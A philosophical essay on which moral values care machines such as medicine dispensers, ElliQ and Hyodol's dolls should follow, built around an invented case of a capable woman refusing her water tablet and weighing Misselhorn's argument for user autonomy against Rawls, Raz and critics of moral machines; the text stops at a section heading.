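# Whose moral values should a care machine follow? Value pluralism and autonomy in the design of care systems

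## What moral decisions does a care machine face?

A care machine is a robot or software system that helps look after a person, the care recipient, and chooses some of its actions without a human instructing it each time. Examples include medicine dispensers, talking companion devices and experimental household robots. Much of their work consists of practical tasks, such as reminding the care recipient to drink, handing out tablets or calling someone after a fall. These tasks can raise moral problems. Reminders that come too often are nagging, and an alert on a daughter's phone reveals a fall that her mother might have kept to herself. Whoever builds or sets up such a machine therefore makes moral choices, sometimes without noticing. Machine ethics is the branch of philosophy concerned with which moral standards machines should follow. Elder care has become a standard example in the field,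 largely because many societies expect more old people and too few carers.

### A refused tablet

Mrs Brandt, an invented but ordinary case, is 81 and lives alone with a machine that hands out her medicines. Every morning she is due a water tablet for heart failure. She refuses it on Thursdays because she sings in a choir and the tablet sends her to the toilet repeatedly. She knows what the tablet does, that her ankles swell when she skips it, and that skipping it often could put her in hospital. She has decision-making capacity, meaning that she can understand, weigh and communicate this particular decision.

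The machine can accept her refusal, which leaves the decision to her but also leaves her heart at risk. It can ask again in an hour, in case she refused only because it was a bad moment, though this causes some friction at home. It can try to persuade her, perhaps by suggesting that she ask her nurse about a later dose on choir days or by bringing up last winter's hospital stay. This may remind her of a fact she had forgotten, or it may just wear her down. Or it can report the refusal to the nurse, who is qualified to assess it, or to her daughter, but either report takes away her control over who knows what she does with her own tablets.

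A human care worker in someone's home can follow guidance from NICE, the body that writes guidance for health and social care in England. NICE lists the person's right to decline among the six "rights" of giving medicines, along with the right dose and the right time. When someone declines, the worker should consider waiting a short while before offering the medicine again, and should ask whether something like pain is the reason. The worker records the refusal and tells the care provider, which should take account of the person's expectations of confidentiality when handling the information. Under NICE's *Managing medicines in care homes*, staff in residential homes record the refusal, and the reason if the resident gives one, and tell the prescriber on the further condition that the resident agrees.

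Care machines mostly handle moral decisions through their settings. Catrin Misselhorn, a philosopher at Göttingen, asks in *Artificial Moral Agents* how often and how obtrusively a care system should remind somebody, how long it should wait before alerting anyone that a person has stopped moving, and whether it should monitor all the time. She reads these as conflicts between autonomy, privacy, physical health and the concerns of relatives. She raises them as questions for machines with moral capacities, but the settings on even a very simple device already answer them. Reminders every ten minutes until a pill is taken put health above the person's peace and quiet. A no-movement alarm that waits two hours may leave someone on the floor for that long, while one that waits twenty minutes triggers a phone call during every long nap. A log of refusals lets the nurse spot a pattern, but anyone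 else with a login can see it too. Switching a function off also ranks these values, but in a different order.

The Evondos robot, a Finnish dispenser that releases sachets of tablets at set times, follows a safety rule that can override a client's choice. *Evondos Medication Dispensing Service* (2019), an assessment by Digi-HTA, a Finnish scheme for digital health products, reports that home care staff are notified when a client does not take a dose. The robot then keeps the missed sachet inside so that the client cannot take it later and risk an overdose. This is sensible and may prevent real harm with some medicines, but it would also stop Mrs Brandt from taking her tablet if she had planned to do so after rehearsal. Staff would also be notified whether or not she had agreed to that in the morning.

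Other makers have made different choices. In Intuition Robotics' *ElliQ Connect*, an app for the families of people who own the tabletop companion ElliQ, relatives can suggest reminders, which the older person then approves. Relatives can also track medication adherence, but the company mentions approval only for the reminders. Mrs Brandt could therefore refuse a reminder her daughter suggested, but it isn't clear that she could stop her daughter from seeing that she had skipped a dose.

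### Care machines in use in late 2026

Misselhorn (2024), in *Machine Ethics in Care*, describes the care machine people tend to imagine as a robotic butler that brings food and medicine, helps its owner get out of bed and wash, notices falls and provides some entertainment. She adds that such machines are "not yet available on the market", though prototypes exist. Nearly three years later, this is still true of the butler. ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026) calls the helpful, lifelike home robot "still mostly a pipe dream". In October 2026, a developer in Japan was still working on a robot for care staff's laundry. 서 (2026) watched it shake out a T-shirt and spread it on the floor, and reported on it for a Korean newspaper in *'세탁물 정리하는 로봇, 삼킴 살피는 AI' 日 돌봄 해법은*.

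The closest thing to the butler in an ordinary home may be a wheeled robot in Durham, New Hampshire. ABC News reports that a university laboratory is piloting the robot, a Stretch 4, with one couple, who call it Robbie. It rolls out of the hallway several times a day. It asks Brian Marquis, who has dementia and a brain injury, whether he wants to exercise and waits for a yes or no. It also nudges him to eat lunch and drink water.

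Large numbers of narrower machines already do several of the jobs on Misselhorn's list, so her sentence does not hold for them. Evondos, which makes medicine dispensers, says it serves "tens of thousands of users daily" in the Nordic countries and the Netherlands (Jobindex, *Evondos A/S*). Dispensers of this kind decide very little. They release each dose at a set time and send messages according to a fixed rule, and then humans take over. Digi-HTA advises care providers to write their own plan for how staff respond to alerts. *Smila care service* (2023), an assessment of a similar product, however, cites a systematic review by Faisal in which about half the devices notified the client, a family member or nursing staff of a missed dose.

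Medicine dispensers do not suit every client. FinCCHTA's *Evondos® medicine-dispensing service* (2023), a later assessment from Finland's national coordinating unit for such reviews, tells care providers to select users carefully, and the 2019 assessment warned that the service may not suit people with delusions or in the later stages of dementia. There was little evidence of benefit in 2019. In the one peer-reviewed study of the Evondos robot that Digi-HTA found, clients took between 97.7 and 99.0 percent of sachets at the right time. Adherence was high, but these figures don't show whether clients wanted the tablets or gave in to the beeping. A project with nine participants found that the users' own choice had a major impact on whether they benefited from the service. The sample is too small to prove much, but the finding is some reason to ask clients whether they want a dispenser.

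Devices built on large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, leave more decisions to the machine. ElliQ looks like a small table lamp and starts conversations unprompted. Pluribus News' *As America's population ages, states are looking to AI* reports that in March 2026 Washington became the first US state to let Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, pay for it. ElliQ gives medication reminders and checks in daily. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Intuition Robotics secures Medicaid coverage for social AI robot ElliQ*, it also watches for changes in behaviour and raises a "check-engine-light" alert when it estimates that a clinician should assess the user. The machine therefore decides when to tell a professional, with no human in between. Telecare Aware's *AI-powered senior companions hit the tabletops at CES* describes how carers can also set goals that ElliQ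 promotes to the older person during the day, so a friendly suggestion to take a walk may have come from a son in another city. Participants in the Washington programme can return the device, and the maker promises free collection in ElliQ's *Check your eligibility now*.

In South Korea, the startup Hyodol says that around 14,500 of its soft, childlike care dolls are in use, many of them provided by local governments, according to Geo News' *In ageing South Korea, AI dolls care for the elderly* (2026). The doll converses using ChatGPT and scripts that the company's head wrote after interviewing older people, and it reminds its owner about meals and medicines. Users consent beforehand to sharing certain recordings about sleep, mood, meals and pain with their welfare workers. Semafor's *ChatGPT-powered dolls are becoming caregivers in South Korea* (2025) reports that the doll also notifies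 family members when its sensors detect an emergency.

One of the doll's scripted greetings is "I waited for you all day." The company designed it to seem dependent on its owner, because many older Koreans feel empty once nobody needs them. Bang Chun-ja, who is 78 and lives alone, told the reporter that she is never hurt when she is with it. That comfort is real, and it also makes the doll far more persuasive than a beeping box. Refusing a pill is presumably harder when it seems to come from a loving grandchild than when it comes from a drawer.

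These devices decide on their own when to speak, how to word the message, and in some cases whether a change is serious enough to report. None of their makers describes a step in which the machine weighs Mrs Brandt's reasons for refusing against the danger to her heart and then chooses what to do.

### Moral effects, built-in values and moral reasoning

In 2006 the philosopher James Moor distinguished four kinds of moral agent, which Misselhorn illustrates with examples. Ethical impact agents, the lowest kind, are machines that merely have moral effects. A digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time does some good, but only through how people use it. Implicit moral agents have values built into them. A cockpit alarm that sounds when the aircraft comes too close to the ground embodies a concern for safety, and a slot machine built to keep people playing embodies a vice. Explicit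 moral agents represent morally relevant facts and use them to choose between actions. Full ethical agents, the highest kind, also have consciousness, intentionality and free will, and so far only humans qualify.

An alarm clock that reminded Mrs Brandt to take her tablets would only have moral effects. The Evondos robot is an implicit moral agent, because its designers guarded against overdoses through the way it stores missed sachets, so it needs no concept of an overdose. An explicit moral agent would have to represent facts such as "she understands the risk", "this is the third refusal this month" and "she does not want her daughter to know", and its next action would have to depend on them. Devices with language models are harder to classify. A doll that runs on ChatGPT can talk sensibly about why somebody might skip a tablet, and its next remark will depend on her answer, but it is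 debatable whether this amounts to representing moral facts. If a consent form or a sensor threshold determines who is told about her health, that part of the device is at most an implicit moral agent, however fluently the device talks.

Misselhorn uses a comparison with chess to argue that a programmed machine can make moral decisions, against the objection that its designers have already made them. A chess program's developers do not prescribe each move, and they could not, since the program plays far better than they do. It represents the board, works out which moves the rules allow and picks the most promising. An explicit moral agent would choose among possible actions in the same way, using moral criteria. It would be an agent in this functional sense but would bear no responsibility. The comparison shows convincingly that designers need not foresee every choice. It is a weaker reason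 to shift the deeper responsibility away from them, because everybody agrees on what counts as winning in chess, while people dispute what counts as success in the refusal case. Misselhorn herself says that such machines follow the moral norms they are given without reflecting on or challenging them, so a great deal depends on who sets those norms.

### Top-down, bottom-up and hybrid design

Top-down design is one of three ways engineers can get norms into a machine. They build in moral principles, and the machine applies them to cases. Misselhorn describes this as an inference: an action is right if and only if it has a certain feature; this action has that feature; so this action is right.

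An early program called Jeremy, which Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen named after the utilitarian Jeremy Bentham, makes the method concrete. Jeremy only gave advice. For each possible action, the user entered how pleasant or unpleasant it would be for each person affected, from +2 to −2, and how likely that was: 0.2 for low, 0.5 for medium, 0.8 for high. In outline, the score of an action is then

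score = sum over all persons of (pleasantness × probability).

Some made-up numbers for Mrs Brandt's case show how the calculation works. If the machine tells her daughter, Mrs Brandt will very likely be annoyed (−1 × 0.8 = −0.8) and the daughter may well be greatly relieved (+2 × 0.5 = +1.0), for a total of +0.2. If it keeps quiet, Mrs Brandt may be content (+1 × 0.5 = +0.5) and there is a small chance that the daughter worries (−1 × 0.2 = −0.2), for a total of +0.3. Keeping quiet therefore scores slightly higher. If the likelihood of the daughter's relief is raised from medium to high, reporting scores much higher, at 0.8 to 0.3. The user can check every step, which is the great attraction of top-down design. But the answer depends on guesses about other people's feelings, and the sum ignores the fact that the tablets are Mrs Brandt's business.

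In bottom-up design, the machine learns moral behaviour from examples. Developers might collect thousands of refusals, have experienced carers judge what to do in each, and train a neural network to extend the pattern to new ones. This fits moral particularism, the view that good moral judgment responds to the features of each situation rather than applying strict principles. Misselhorn doubts that a purely bottom-up system belongs in care, because its behaviour is hard to predict and explain, and the person who bears the risk is frail. The machine's behaviour would also depend on who judged the examples, since a machine trained on the judgments of anxious carers would report refusals often.

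Hybrid design fixes a framework of values and lets the machine learn within it. Designers might specify that health, privacy and Mrs Brandt's own choices all count, and the machine might then learn from her how much each counts on a given day. Misselhorn prefers this approach for care, though she thinks no approach is best for every purpose. Somebody must still choose the framework, just as somebody must choose the principle in a top-down system or the judges in a bottom-up one.

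### Autonomy, paternalism and the principles of medical ethics

Autonomy is the value most often included in such frameworks, and writers on care machines use the word in at least three senses. Engineers call a machine autonomous when it operates without direct human control. Personal autonomy is a person's capacity and right to run their life by their own values. Mrs Brandt exercises it when she puts the choir before the tablet, and she would exercise it just as much if her reasons were poor. Some philosophers find this account too individualistic and defend relational autonomy, the view that autonomy is formed and sustained through relationships.

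For Immanuel Kant, by contrast, a will is autonomous when it gives itself the moral law. An autonomous person acts on principles that she could will everyone to follow, and does so because they are right, not because of what she happens to want. Kant would call a love of singing an inclination, and we can't judge a person's moral autonomy by whether she follows it. He also thought that people have duties to themselves, including a duty to preserve their own lives. Serving autonomy in Kant's sense would be a strange task for a care machine, and people who say that such a machine should respect autonomy nearly always mean the personal kind.

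Paternalism means interfering with a person's choice for that person's own good. If the machine asks Mrs Brandt once more whether she is sure, it hardly interferes. If it messages her daughter against her wishes so that the daughter will make her take the tablet, it is interfering for Mrs Brandt's own good, which is paternalism. If Mrs Brandt were refusing treatment for an infection that could spread to her neighbours, sending the same message to protect them would not be paternalism, whether or not it was justified.

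These ideas fit into a standard list in medical ethics, which Tom Beauchamp and James Childress proposed in *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* (1979). Its four principles are respect for autonomy, nonmaleficence (do not harm), beneficence (do good) and justice (share benefits and burdens fairly). All four apply when a patient refuses her water tablet. Respect for autonomy favours letting her refuse, and beneficence favours trying to change her mind. Nonmaleficence counts against frightening or humiliating her into compliance. Justice is relevant because each alert may send a nurse to her, which leaves the nurse less time for others. The principles have no fixed order of importance, so users have to balance them case by case.

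*Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care* (Leineweber, Keusgen and colleagues, 2025) reviews 248 publications using the same four principles plus explicability, which means roughly that people can understand a system and know who answers for it. The review found at least 60 broad ethical aspects, many of which have both good and bad sides. For example, a robot can make a person less dependent on other people but more dependent on the robot. The review classes conflicts between principles or claims as "unsettled questions", a category that would include the case of Mrs Brandt's tablet.

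### Two kinds of pluralism

People often explain such unsettled questions by saying that "everyone has different values". The phrase runs together two claims that need separate treatment.

Value pluralism, whose best-known modern defender is Isaiah Berlin, holds that there are several basic values, which can conflict and cannot all be reduced to one. If it is true, Mrs Brandt's health and her say over her own life are different goods, and she loses something valuable whatever is decided on Thursday, even if the decision is right. Bentham held the opposite view, monism, since he thought that only pleasure and the absence of suffering matter in the end, and the program named after him is monist too.

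Reasonable pluralism is John Rawls's claim that careful, fair-minded people in a free society will go on disagreeing about ethics. He argued that this happens because of what he called the burdens of judgment, such as evidence that is hard to weigh and different life experiences. The claim doesn't settle which of them is right, or whether the right answer involves one basic value or several.

Value pluralism and reasonable pluralism can each be true without the other. Suppose that long and free discussion led everybody in Mrs Brandt's town to agree that health, privacy and running one's own life are separate goods, and that running one's own life takes priority on choir days. Reasonable pluralism would no longer hold there, because the disagreement would be gone. Value pluralism could still be true, because the goods would still be separate and would still conflict on choir days. Suppose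 instead that Bentham was right and there is only one basic value. The case for his theory might be so hard to assess that Mrs Brandt's nurse, a devout Catholic, and her daughter, a convinced Kantian, rejected it all their lives after thinking about it as carefully as anyone could. They would be wrong but reasonable, so reasonable pluralism would be true even though value pluralism was false.

The two claims create different problems for a designer. If value pluralism is true, a machine that adds everything up into one score leaves something out, even in a household where nobody disagrees. If reasonable pluralism is true, a designer who has found the correct moral theory still has to explain to the nurse, the daughter and Mrs Brandt why a machine in Mrs Brandt's kitchen should act on it.

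## May designers build in moral values when reasonable people disagree?

One way to avoid justifying a moral theory to Mrs Brandt's household is to keep morality out of the machine. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) recommend roughly this in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*. By "artificial moral agent" they mean a robot that reasons about moral matters beyond safety, without a human's input at the time. They examine six reasons machine ethicists have given for building such robots, including that robots will inevitably need moral reasoning and that it would stop them from harming people. They find none convincing, and they want a moratorium on selling robots with supposed ethical skills until somebody offers better reasons.

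### Safe machines instead of moral ones

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins base their case on the difference between being in a morally charged situation and having a moral role. A therapy dog in a care home could easily hurt a frail resident, so its trainers teach it to be gentle and reliable, but nobody wants it to reason about ethics. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins say the same about Corti, software that listens to emergency calls and estimates from the caller's speech and breathing whether a heart attack is likely. Lives are at stake, but the human operator makes the decision.

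Engineers already know a lot about stopping machines from hurting people. Lift doors have sensors, lawnmowers have guards, and people keep chainsaws away from young children. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins see no reason to treat robots differently. They also object to calling a product "moral", because the word encourages users to believe that the robot cares about them. And they doubt that anyone can say what a moral machine ought to do. If an old person asks a robot for a fourth glass of wine, fetching it may contribute to bad health, but refusing restricts the person's autonomy.

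The wine example raises a problem for their own proposal, though. A robot with no moral reasoning still either brings the wine or leaves it in the kitchen, and its designer can't settle which it should do just by requiring it to be "safe".

Eight machine ethicists and commentators answered the critics in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019). They disagree with each other almost as much as with the critics. The roboticist Alan Winfield is sceptical about using moral machines in the real world, but he calls the demand for a moratorium premature because explicit moral agents existed only as a handful of laboratory prototypes. He is also worried because he and a colleague turned an ethical robot into an aggressive one by changing less than one line of its code.

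Fabio Fossa, a philosopher, replies with a case about safety. He imagines a patient whose illness has weakened her body but not her judgment, and a robot that feeds her without hurting her. She decides to stop eating and let herself die, but the robot keeps feeding her. The robot is still safe in the engineer's sense, but many people would think it was seriously wronging her.

Formosa and Ryan's *Making Moral Machines* makes the same point with an example of refused medicine, and explains more precisely when safety is not enough. A machine may need moral reasoning if its inaction would allow harm, if it has to weigh one person's safety against another's, or if safety conflicts with another value such as autonomy. In each case, passing the decision to a human must also be impossible, too slow or otherwise unsuitable. A toaster never meets these conditions, so it only needs to be safe.

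This seems to leave a lot of room for a merely safe machine in Mrs Brandt's kitchen. A missed water tablet is rarely an emergency, and a nurse could decide what to do about it that afternoon. The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson, who also contributed to the *Responses*, would go further and keep machines from acting autonomously wherever there is no consensus on the right behaviour. But the nurse can only decide if the machine tells her about the refusal, and Mrs Brandt may object to its telling her. Bringing in a human is therefore one of the disputed options and can't be a neutral alternative to them.

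Adam Poulsen, first author of the *Responses*, proposes a compromise he calls limited moral freedom. Designers first make the machine safe, then decide in which situations it may make moral choices. In those situations, it adapts to the values of the person using it, but safety takes priority whenever the two conflict. Poulsen's example is a self-driving wheelchair with sensors that stop it before it hits anything. An impatient user may take over the steering and speed, because independence matters too. If she is about to run into somebody, the wheelchair locks her out of the controls and drives itself again.

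Poulsen argues that machines should have only this much freedom as long as nobody knows the absolute moral truths. His scheme works well for collisions, since hardly anyone defends a right to drive into people. But putting safety first is a moral ranking, and it becomes controversial when only the user is at risk. In the example of the fourth glass of wine, Poulsen says designers should always put wellbeing, which he considers an intrinsic value of care, ahead of pleasure, which he considers extrinsic. Many sensible old people would sometimes put pleasure first.

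Erica Neely, another philosopher in the group, thinks the answer depends on what the robot is for. If it is only there to help with physical tasks, it should bring the wine. If the user took it in to look after her health, she has agreed in advance to some paternalism, and it should probably refuse. Neely qualifies this because patients may withdraw from treatment they once accepted, and because a fourth glass may do a dying person more good than harm. Her proposal at least makes the user's own agreement central, but it requires a machine that lets the user change her mind.

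The two sides also disagree about how moral machines would affect the people around them. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins warn that people who hand over moral decisions may lose the skill of making them. Poulsen compares this to Socrates' fear that writing would make people forgetful, which he says nobody has ever shown to be true. Formosa and Ryan take the worry more seriously, at least in care work, where carers practise important moral skills while looking after vulnerable people. They treat it as a reason to be careful about how much people hand over, and it seems to justify no more than that.

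### The values inside an alarm threshold

A simple alarm shows why designers can't leave values out. Suppose a sensor notices that Mrs Brandt has stopped moving, and software estimates the probability p that she is in trouble. Let M stand for how bad it is to miss a real emergency, and F for how bad it is to send a needless alert. On average, silence costs p × M and an alert costs (1 − p) × F. Sending the alert is the better choice when

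p × M > (1 − p) × F, which is the same as p > F / (F + M).

Setting an alarm to go off at a probability of 10 percent therefore means treating a missed emergency as nine times as bad as a needless alert. At 2 percent, the ratio is 49 to 1. Medical data can help estimate p, for instance by showing how often people of her age who lie still for an hour have fallen. No data can supply the ratio, because F includes her embarrassment, her daughter's lost afternoon and the feeling of being watched. A designer who copies the 10 percent threshold from a competitor's manual is still choosing the nine-to-one ratio. Leaving the alarm out is equivalent to setting the threshold at 100 percent, which gives no weight to a missed emergency.

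This doesn't prove that the machine itself should do moral reasoning. The philosopher Alejandro Rosas notes in the *Responses* that a care robot can follow rules of the form "if the facts are p, do x", which its programmers derived from ethical principles that the program itself doesn't contain. Such a robot is easier to check, and its owner is less likely to mistake it for a friend with a conscience. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins may well be right to prefer it. But its makers have still built values into it, and they owe Mrs Brandt an explanation of the nine to one just as much as the makers of a moral machine would.

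Designers also have to answer for the results. Misselhorn denies that care machines can bear responsibility, and the Andersons say that a machine's designers and builders should be blamed for its unethical behaviour. Formosa and Ryan discuss the responsibility gap. If a machine makes some decisions on its own, its makers may not be fully responsible for them, and perhaps no one else is either. They think that law or convention can close the gap, for example by making manufacturers or owners liable, or by requiring insurance. A dog's owner can likewise be liable for what the dog does without fully controlling it.

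Insurance would pay for Mrs Brandt's broken hip, but it wouldn't settle who should have chosen the threshold. The problem gets worse if the machine takes its values from her, since a company could then point to the settings and blame an 81-year-old for her own fall. The machine's designers would still be responsible for the options they gave her, the default, and how well they explained both. Winfield suggests that an old person should be able to ask her robot what it would do if she forgot her medicine, and get a plain answer. Without that, it would be unfair to hold her responsible for her choices.

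### Why careful people disagree

People who have thought hard about the ratio still come to different answers. Rawls called reasonable pluralism a basic feature of democracy in *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* (1997), and he explained it by six burdens of judgment. Misselhorn applies them to care machines. In her paraphrase they are, with examples added here:

1. The evidence is complex and often conflicting. Mrs Brandt's ankles swell after choir days, which may mean that her heart is struggling or that she stood for two hours in a warm hall.
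2. People who agree about what matters may weigh it differently. Her nurse and her daughter both think that fetching the post is good for her and that the stairs are dangerous, but only the nurse would let her go alone.
3. Moral concepts can be vague and need interpretation. Everyone wants to protect dignity, but some people find it more dignified to have a machine wash them than a stranger, and others find it less so.
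4. Judgment depends on a person's whole experience. A carer who once found a client dead on the floor will probably want a quick alarm. A man whose father spent his last year under constant supervision may want a slow one.
5. Incompatible moral considerations may apply to the same case. A woman lets a machine monitor her sleep on condition that the recordings stay private, and one night they suggest an inherited illness that her sister may have too. The promise counts in favour of silence and the sister's health counts against it.
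6. People can often realise one value only at the expense of another. A bedroom can't be both unobserved all night and under watch for falls.

Misselhorn stresses that Rawls was not a sceptic. One answer about the stairs may be better than the other, even if the nurse and the daughter never agree on which. Not every quarrel in a care household comes from the burdens of judgment, either. If a son wants constant monitoring because he hopes to prove that his mother should sell the house, his view comes from that motive, and the burdens of judgment don't make it reasonable.

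### From disagreement to a right to decide

Misselhorn combines this with normative individualism to draw a conclusion about who should decide. She brings in normative individualism through an earlier paper, *A Softwaremodule for an Ethical Elder Care Robot* (Misselhorn, 2019). On this view, whoever makes a moral decision must justify it by the concerns and interests of everyone it affects. The argument is as follows.

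1. Careful, fair-minded people disagree about many moral questions in care.
2. Where such people disagree, neither experts nor a majority have the authority to settle the question for everyone else.
3. So each person has a moral right to make their own moral decisions.
4. Whoever makes a moral decision must justify it by the concerns and interests of everyone it affects.
5. Many decisions in home care mainly affect the care recipient, and other people's moral claims are secondary.
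6. So the care recipient's right has special weight in those decisions, and experts who fix the machine's values without involving her are acting paternalistically.

Premise 2 is partly a reconstruction. Misselhorn doubts that ethics experts have such authority, and she says only that "one can draw" the right in step 3 as a consequence of reasonable pluralism. She also limits the conclusion to a person who lives at home, has a machine to herself and can still make fundamental decisions about her life. The conclusion doesn't extend to self-driving cars, which put many other people at risk, and she doesn't intend her system for care homes.

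The step from 2 to 3 is the weakest. When reasonable people disagree about whether their town should pay for a bus route or a swimming pool, the council votes, and nobody concludes that each resident has a right to decide. Disagreement about care could just as well lead to a vote, a coin toss or a rule that the family decides. The burdens of judgment also apply to Mrs Brandt as much as to her nurse, so if they give us reason to doubt the nurse's opinion about the tablet, they give us reason to doubt Mrs Brandt's too.

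The tablet differs from the bus route because it goes into Mrs Brandt's body and she lives with most of the consequences. That is a strong reason to leave the decision to her, whether or not people disagree about it. If the whole town agreed that she was being foolish, she would still have the right to skip her tablet. Reasonable pluralism therefore matters less here than Misselhorn suggests. It doesn't create the right, but it helps defend it against someone who says that the experts know what is best for her, because careful experts also disagree on moral questions.

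Normative individualism doesn't supply the missing step either. It holds that everyone affected has to be considered and that only individuals' concerns count in the end, so "the family" and "the health service" have no claims beyond those of their members. But a person can have a claim to consideration without the authority to decide. Parents who choose a treatment for their baby must justify it by the baby's interests, though the baby has no say. To get from consideration to authority, the argument needs a further premise, for example that capable adults usually know their own concerns best or that making the decision matters to them in itself. Misselhorn comes close to the first premise when she says that asking people is the most direct and least paternalistic way to take their concerns into account.

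Misselhorn acknowledges a weakness in asking old people what they want. Some feel useless and think they don't deserve good treatment, or even that they have no right to live. Philosophers use the term "adaptive preferences" for wishes that poverty, oppression or social pressure has deformed. Misselhorn wants researchers to discuss these wishes with old people in interviews and focus groups, not only record them. This is sensible, but somebody has to judge which wishes are deformed, and reasonable people will disagree about that too. For example, when Mrs Brandt says she doesn't want to bother the nurse, she may have a low opinion of herself, or she may want a quiet morning.

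The argument also depends on premise 5 more than it seems to. Misselhorn counts relatives and carers among the people concerned, and a daughter who drives for three hours after every alarm has a stake in where the threshold is set. The word "mainly" in premise 5 leaves open how large such a stake must be before the decision is no longer Mrs Brandt's alone.

### Is the liberal premise contested too?

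Misselhorn treats the right to choose one's own conception of the good as part of what makes a democracy liberal. Some people reject this right, believing that grown children should decide for their elderly parents or that God forbids anyone to neglect the body. If designers may not build in the nurse's Catholicism because reasonable people disagree about it, it is fair to ask why they may build in Misselhorn's liberalism.

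*The Burdens of Judgment and Fallibilism* explains the philosopher Charles Larmore's view that the burdens of judgment support liberal politics through the modest idea of reasonable disagreement, without relying on controversial ideals such as autonomy or value pluralism. On this view, the nurse could accept liberal rules while thinking that people give autonomy far too much weight.

In his review of Rawls's *Political Liberalism*, Sandel (1994) argued that Rawls had escaped one set of controversies only by exposing himself to others. One of his objections is that people disagree about justice as well as the good life, so if disagreement is a reason not to build on any view of the good life, it should also be a reason not to build on a liberal theory of justice. Rawls's defenders can answer that "reasonable" has a moral meaning in his theory. Reasonable people offer each other fair terms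 and don't use state power to impose a doctrine that others could reasonably reject. That answers Sandel only if one accepts this idea of fairness, which is itself a moral idea.

So Mrs Brandt's right to decide follows from the fact of disagreement only with the help of a moral assumption, though it can be a fairly modest one. If she believes that her children should decide for her, she can use her right to hand the decisions to them. The right conflicts only with the belief that they should decide whether or not she agrees, and people who hold that belief would find it hard to explain to her why she should accept her children's decisions.

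### From the state to the kitchen

In *Political Liberalism*, Rawls (2005) asks how citizens who disagree deeply about values can justify the use of state power to one another when they settle constitutional questions and matters of basic justice. His answer relies on public reason, which means arguing from political values that all citizens can share. He does not apply public reason to the background culture of churches, clubs and universities. His principles of justice limit what such associations may do, but they don't apply to the associations' internal life. For example, a church may appoint its leaders without an election, but it may not stop its members from leaving.

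By this standard, a private company may build in moral values fairly freely. A Catholic charity could sell a machine that suggests prayers and argues against skipping tablets, as long as buyers know what they are getting and can return it. The burdens of judgment still apply in the home, because they describe how people think, but Rawls's conclusion about state power doesn't automatically apply there. Misselhorn's argument therefore needs its own justification as a claim about how makers and carers may treat a person.

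Public funding affects which values designers may build in. Washington State pays for ElliQ through Medicaid, and local governments in South Korea provide many of Hyodol's dolls. If a city offered home care only to people who accepted a medicine dispenser, sending the dispenser back would mean giving up the care, and the official who chose its settings would be using something close to state power. But Rawls exempted some public decisions, such as funding for museums, from his strictest demands, and the tone of a robot's voice surely belongs with those. Forcing treatment on a capable adult is different, because Rawls counts the integrity of the person among the basic liberties. A public service would need reasons that citizens of every reasonable outlook could accept before using machines to do this.

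### What rival theories would let designers build in

Rawls's own answer to moral disagreement is overlapping consensus. In *The Domain of the Political and Overlapping Consensus*, Rawls (1989) held that people with different moral views may still agree on one political conception of justice. *Reasonable Pluralism and the Domain of the Political* explains his comparison of this conception to a module that fits into many different outlooks. The agreement is more than a truce because each side supports the conception for its own moral reasons.

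A designer could borrow the method to draw up a short list of values for care. Mrs Brandt, her daughter and her nurse might all agree that the machine must not lie, but for different reasons. The nurse might believe that lying is a sin, the daughter might believe that it treats a person as a mere means, and Mrs Brandt might hate being fooled. They would probably also agree that the machine must not use force or humiliate her, and that it must call for help when she asks. The designer could build in all of these rules without anyone having to give up their religion or philosophy.

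People agree on the list partly because it is short. It doesn't set an acceptable ratio of missed emergencies to needless alerts, and some of its entries are vague. People who agree that a machine must not deceive anyone may still disagree about whether Hyodol's doll is deceptive when it says it has waited all day. Formosa and Ryan note that the principles of bioethics already have broad agreement, and they see the remaining disputes as a problem about how to build moral machines, not a reason to stop building them. That is a fair reply to anyone who demands universal agreement first, but the designer still has to choose numbers such as the alert ratio.

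Liberal neutrality gives more guidance. It holds that institutions should not justify what they do by claiming that one way of life is better than another. The rule concerns reasons, since no machine could be neutral in its effects. Even a polite reminder at eight o'clock makes it a little harder to live without a timetable. A neutral designer may build in things that are useful for almost any way of life, such as reading labels aloud, calling a doctor on request and keeping data secure. The user decides whatever is controversial. On the first day, the machine would ask Mrs Brandt whom it may tell if she refuses a tablet, and it would tell nobody until she had answered.

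If a designer tries to stay neutral by asking users to choose the settings, they face a long list of tiresome questions, and a person who ignores them may end up with no protection. The designer also has to decide what the machine does until the user answers, and a machine that alerts no one in the meantime favours privacy over health. A neutral designer can defend this default as the easiest to reverse, but it does little for someone who falls on the first night, before answering.

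Perfectionists reject neutrality and think institutions may promote good ways of living. The philosopher Joseph Raz defended a liberal version of this view in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He held that autonomy, which he described as being part author of one's own life, is itself a good, at least in modern societies. Autonomy requires certain mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation. Raz also thought autonomy is valuable only when people use it to pursue something worthwhile. He concluded that institutions have no reason to supply worthless options, but should be very reluctant to use coercion, which usually damages the autonomy they are meant to promote.

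A designer who followed Raz could build in many moral values. The machine might tell Mrs Brandt unprompted that some people take their water tablet later in the day and suggest that she ask her nurse about it, since this might let her both sing and stay healthy. It might help her find a lift to rehearsal. It would refuse a relative's request to frighten her into taking the tablet, and it could come without gambling games even if customers wanted them. A neutral designer would object to leaving out the games, at least if the only reason was that gambling is a poor way to spend an evening.

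The two theories differ most clearly if Mrs Brandt tells the machine to do whatever her daughter says and never to ask her again. A neutral designer would let the machine obey, provided Mrs Brandt understood what she was giving up, because people may choose a life of leaving decisions to others. A follower of Raz would have a reason to make the machine check every few months whether she wanted to take some decisions back. She might find these questions a nuisance and could fairly ask why a machine that serves her autonomy won't do as she says.

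## Can a principle agreed by ethicists guide the machine?

A designer who can't choose between liberal neutrality and Raz might set the theories aside and ask ethicists about particular cases. People who disagree about why lying is wrong often agree that a certain lie was wrong, and the same may be true of ethicists. Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson spent more than a decade turning this idea into software. In their method, ethicists judge cases, a program looks for a principle that fits the judgments, and a machine acts on the principle.

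### From Bentham's arithmetic to Ross's duties

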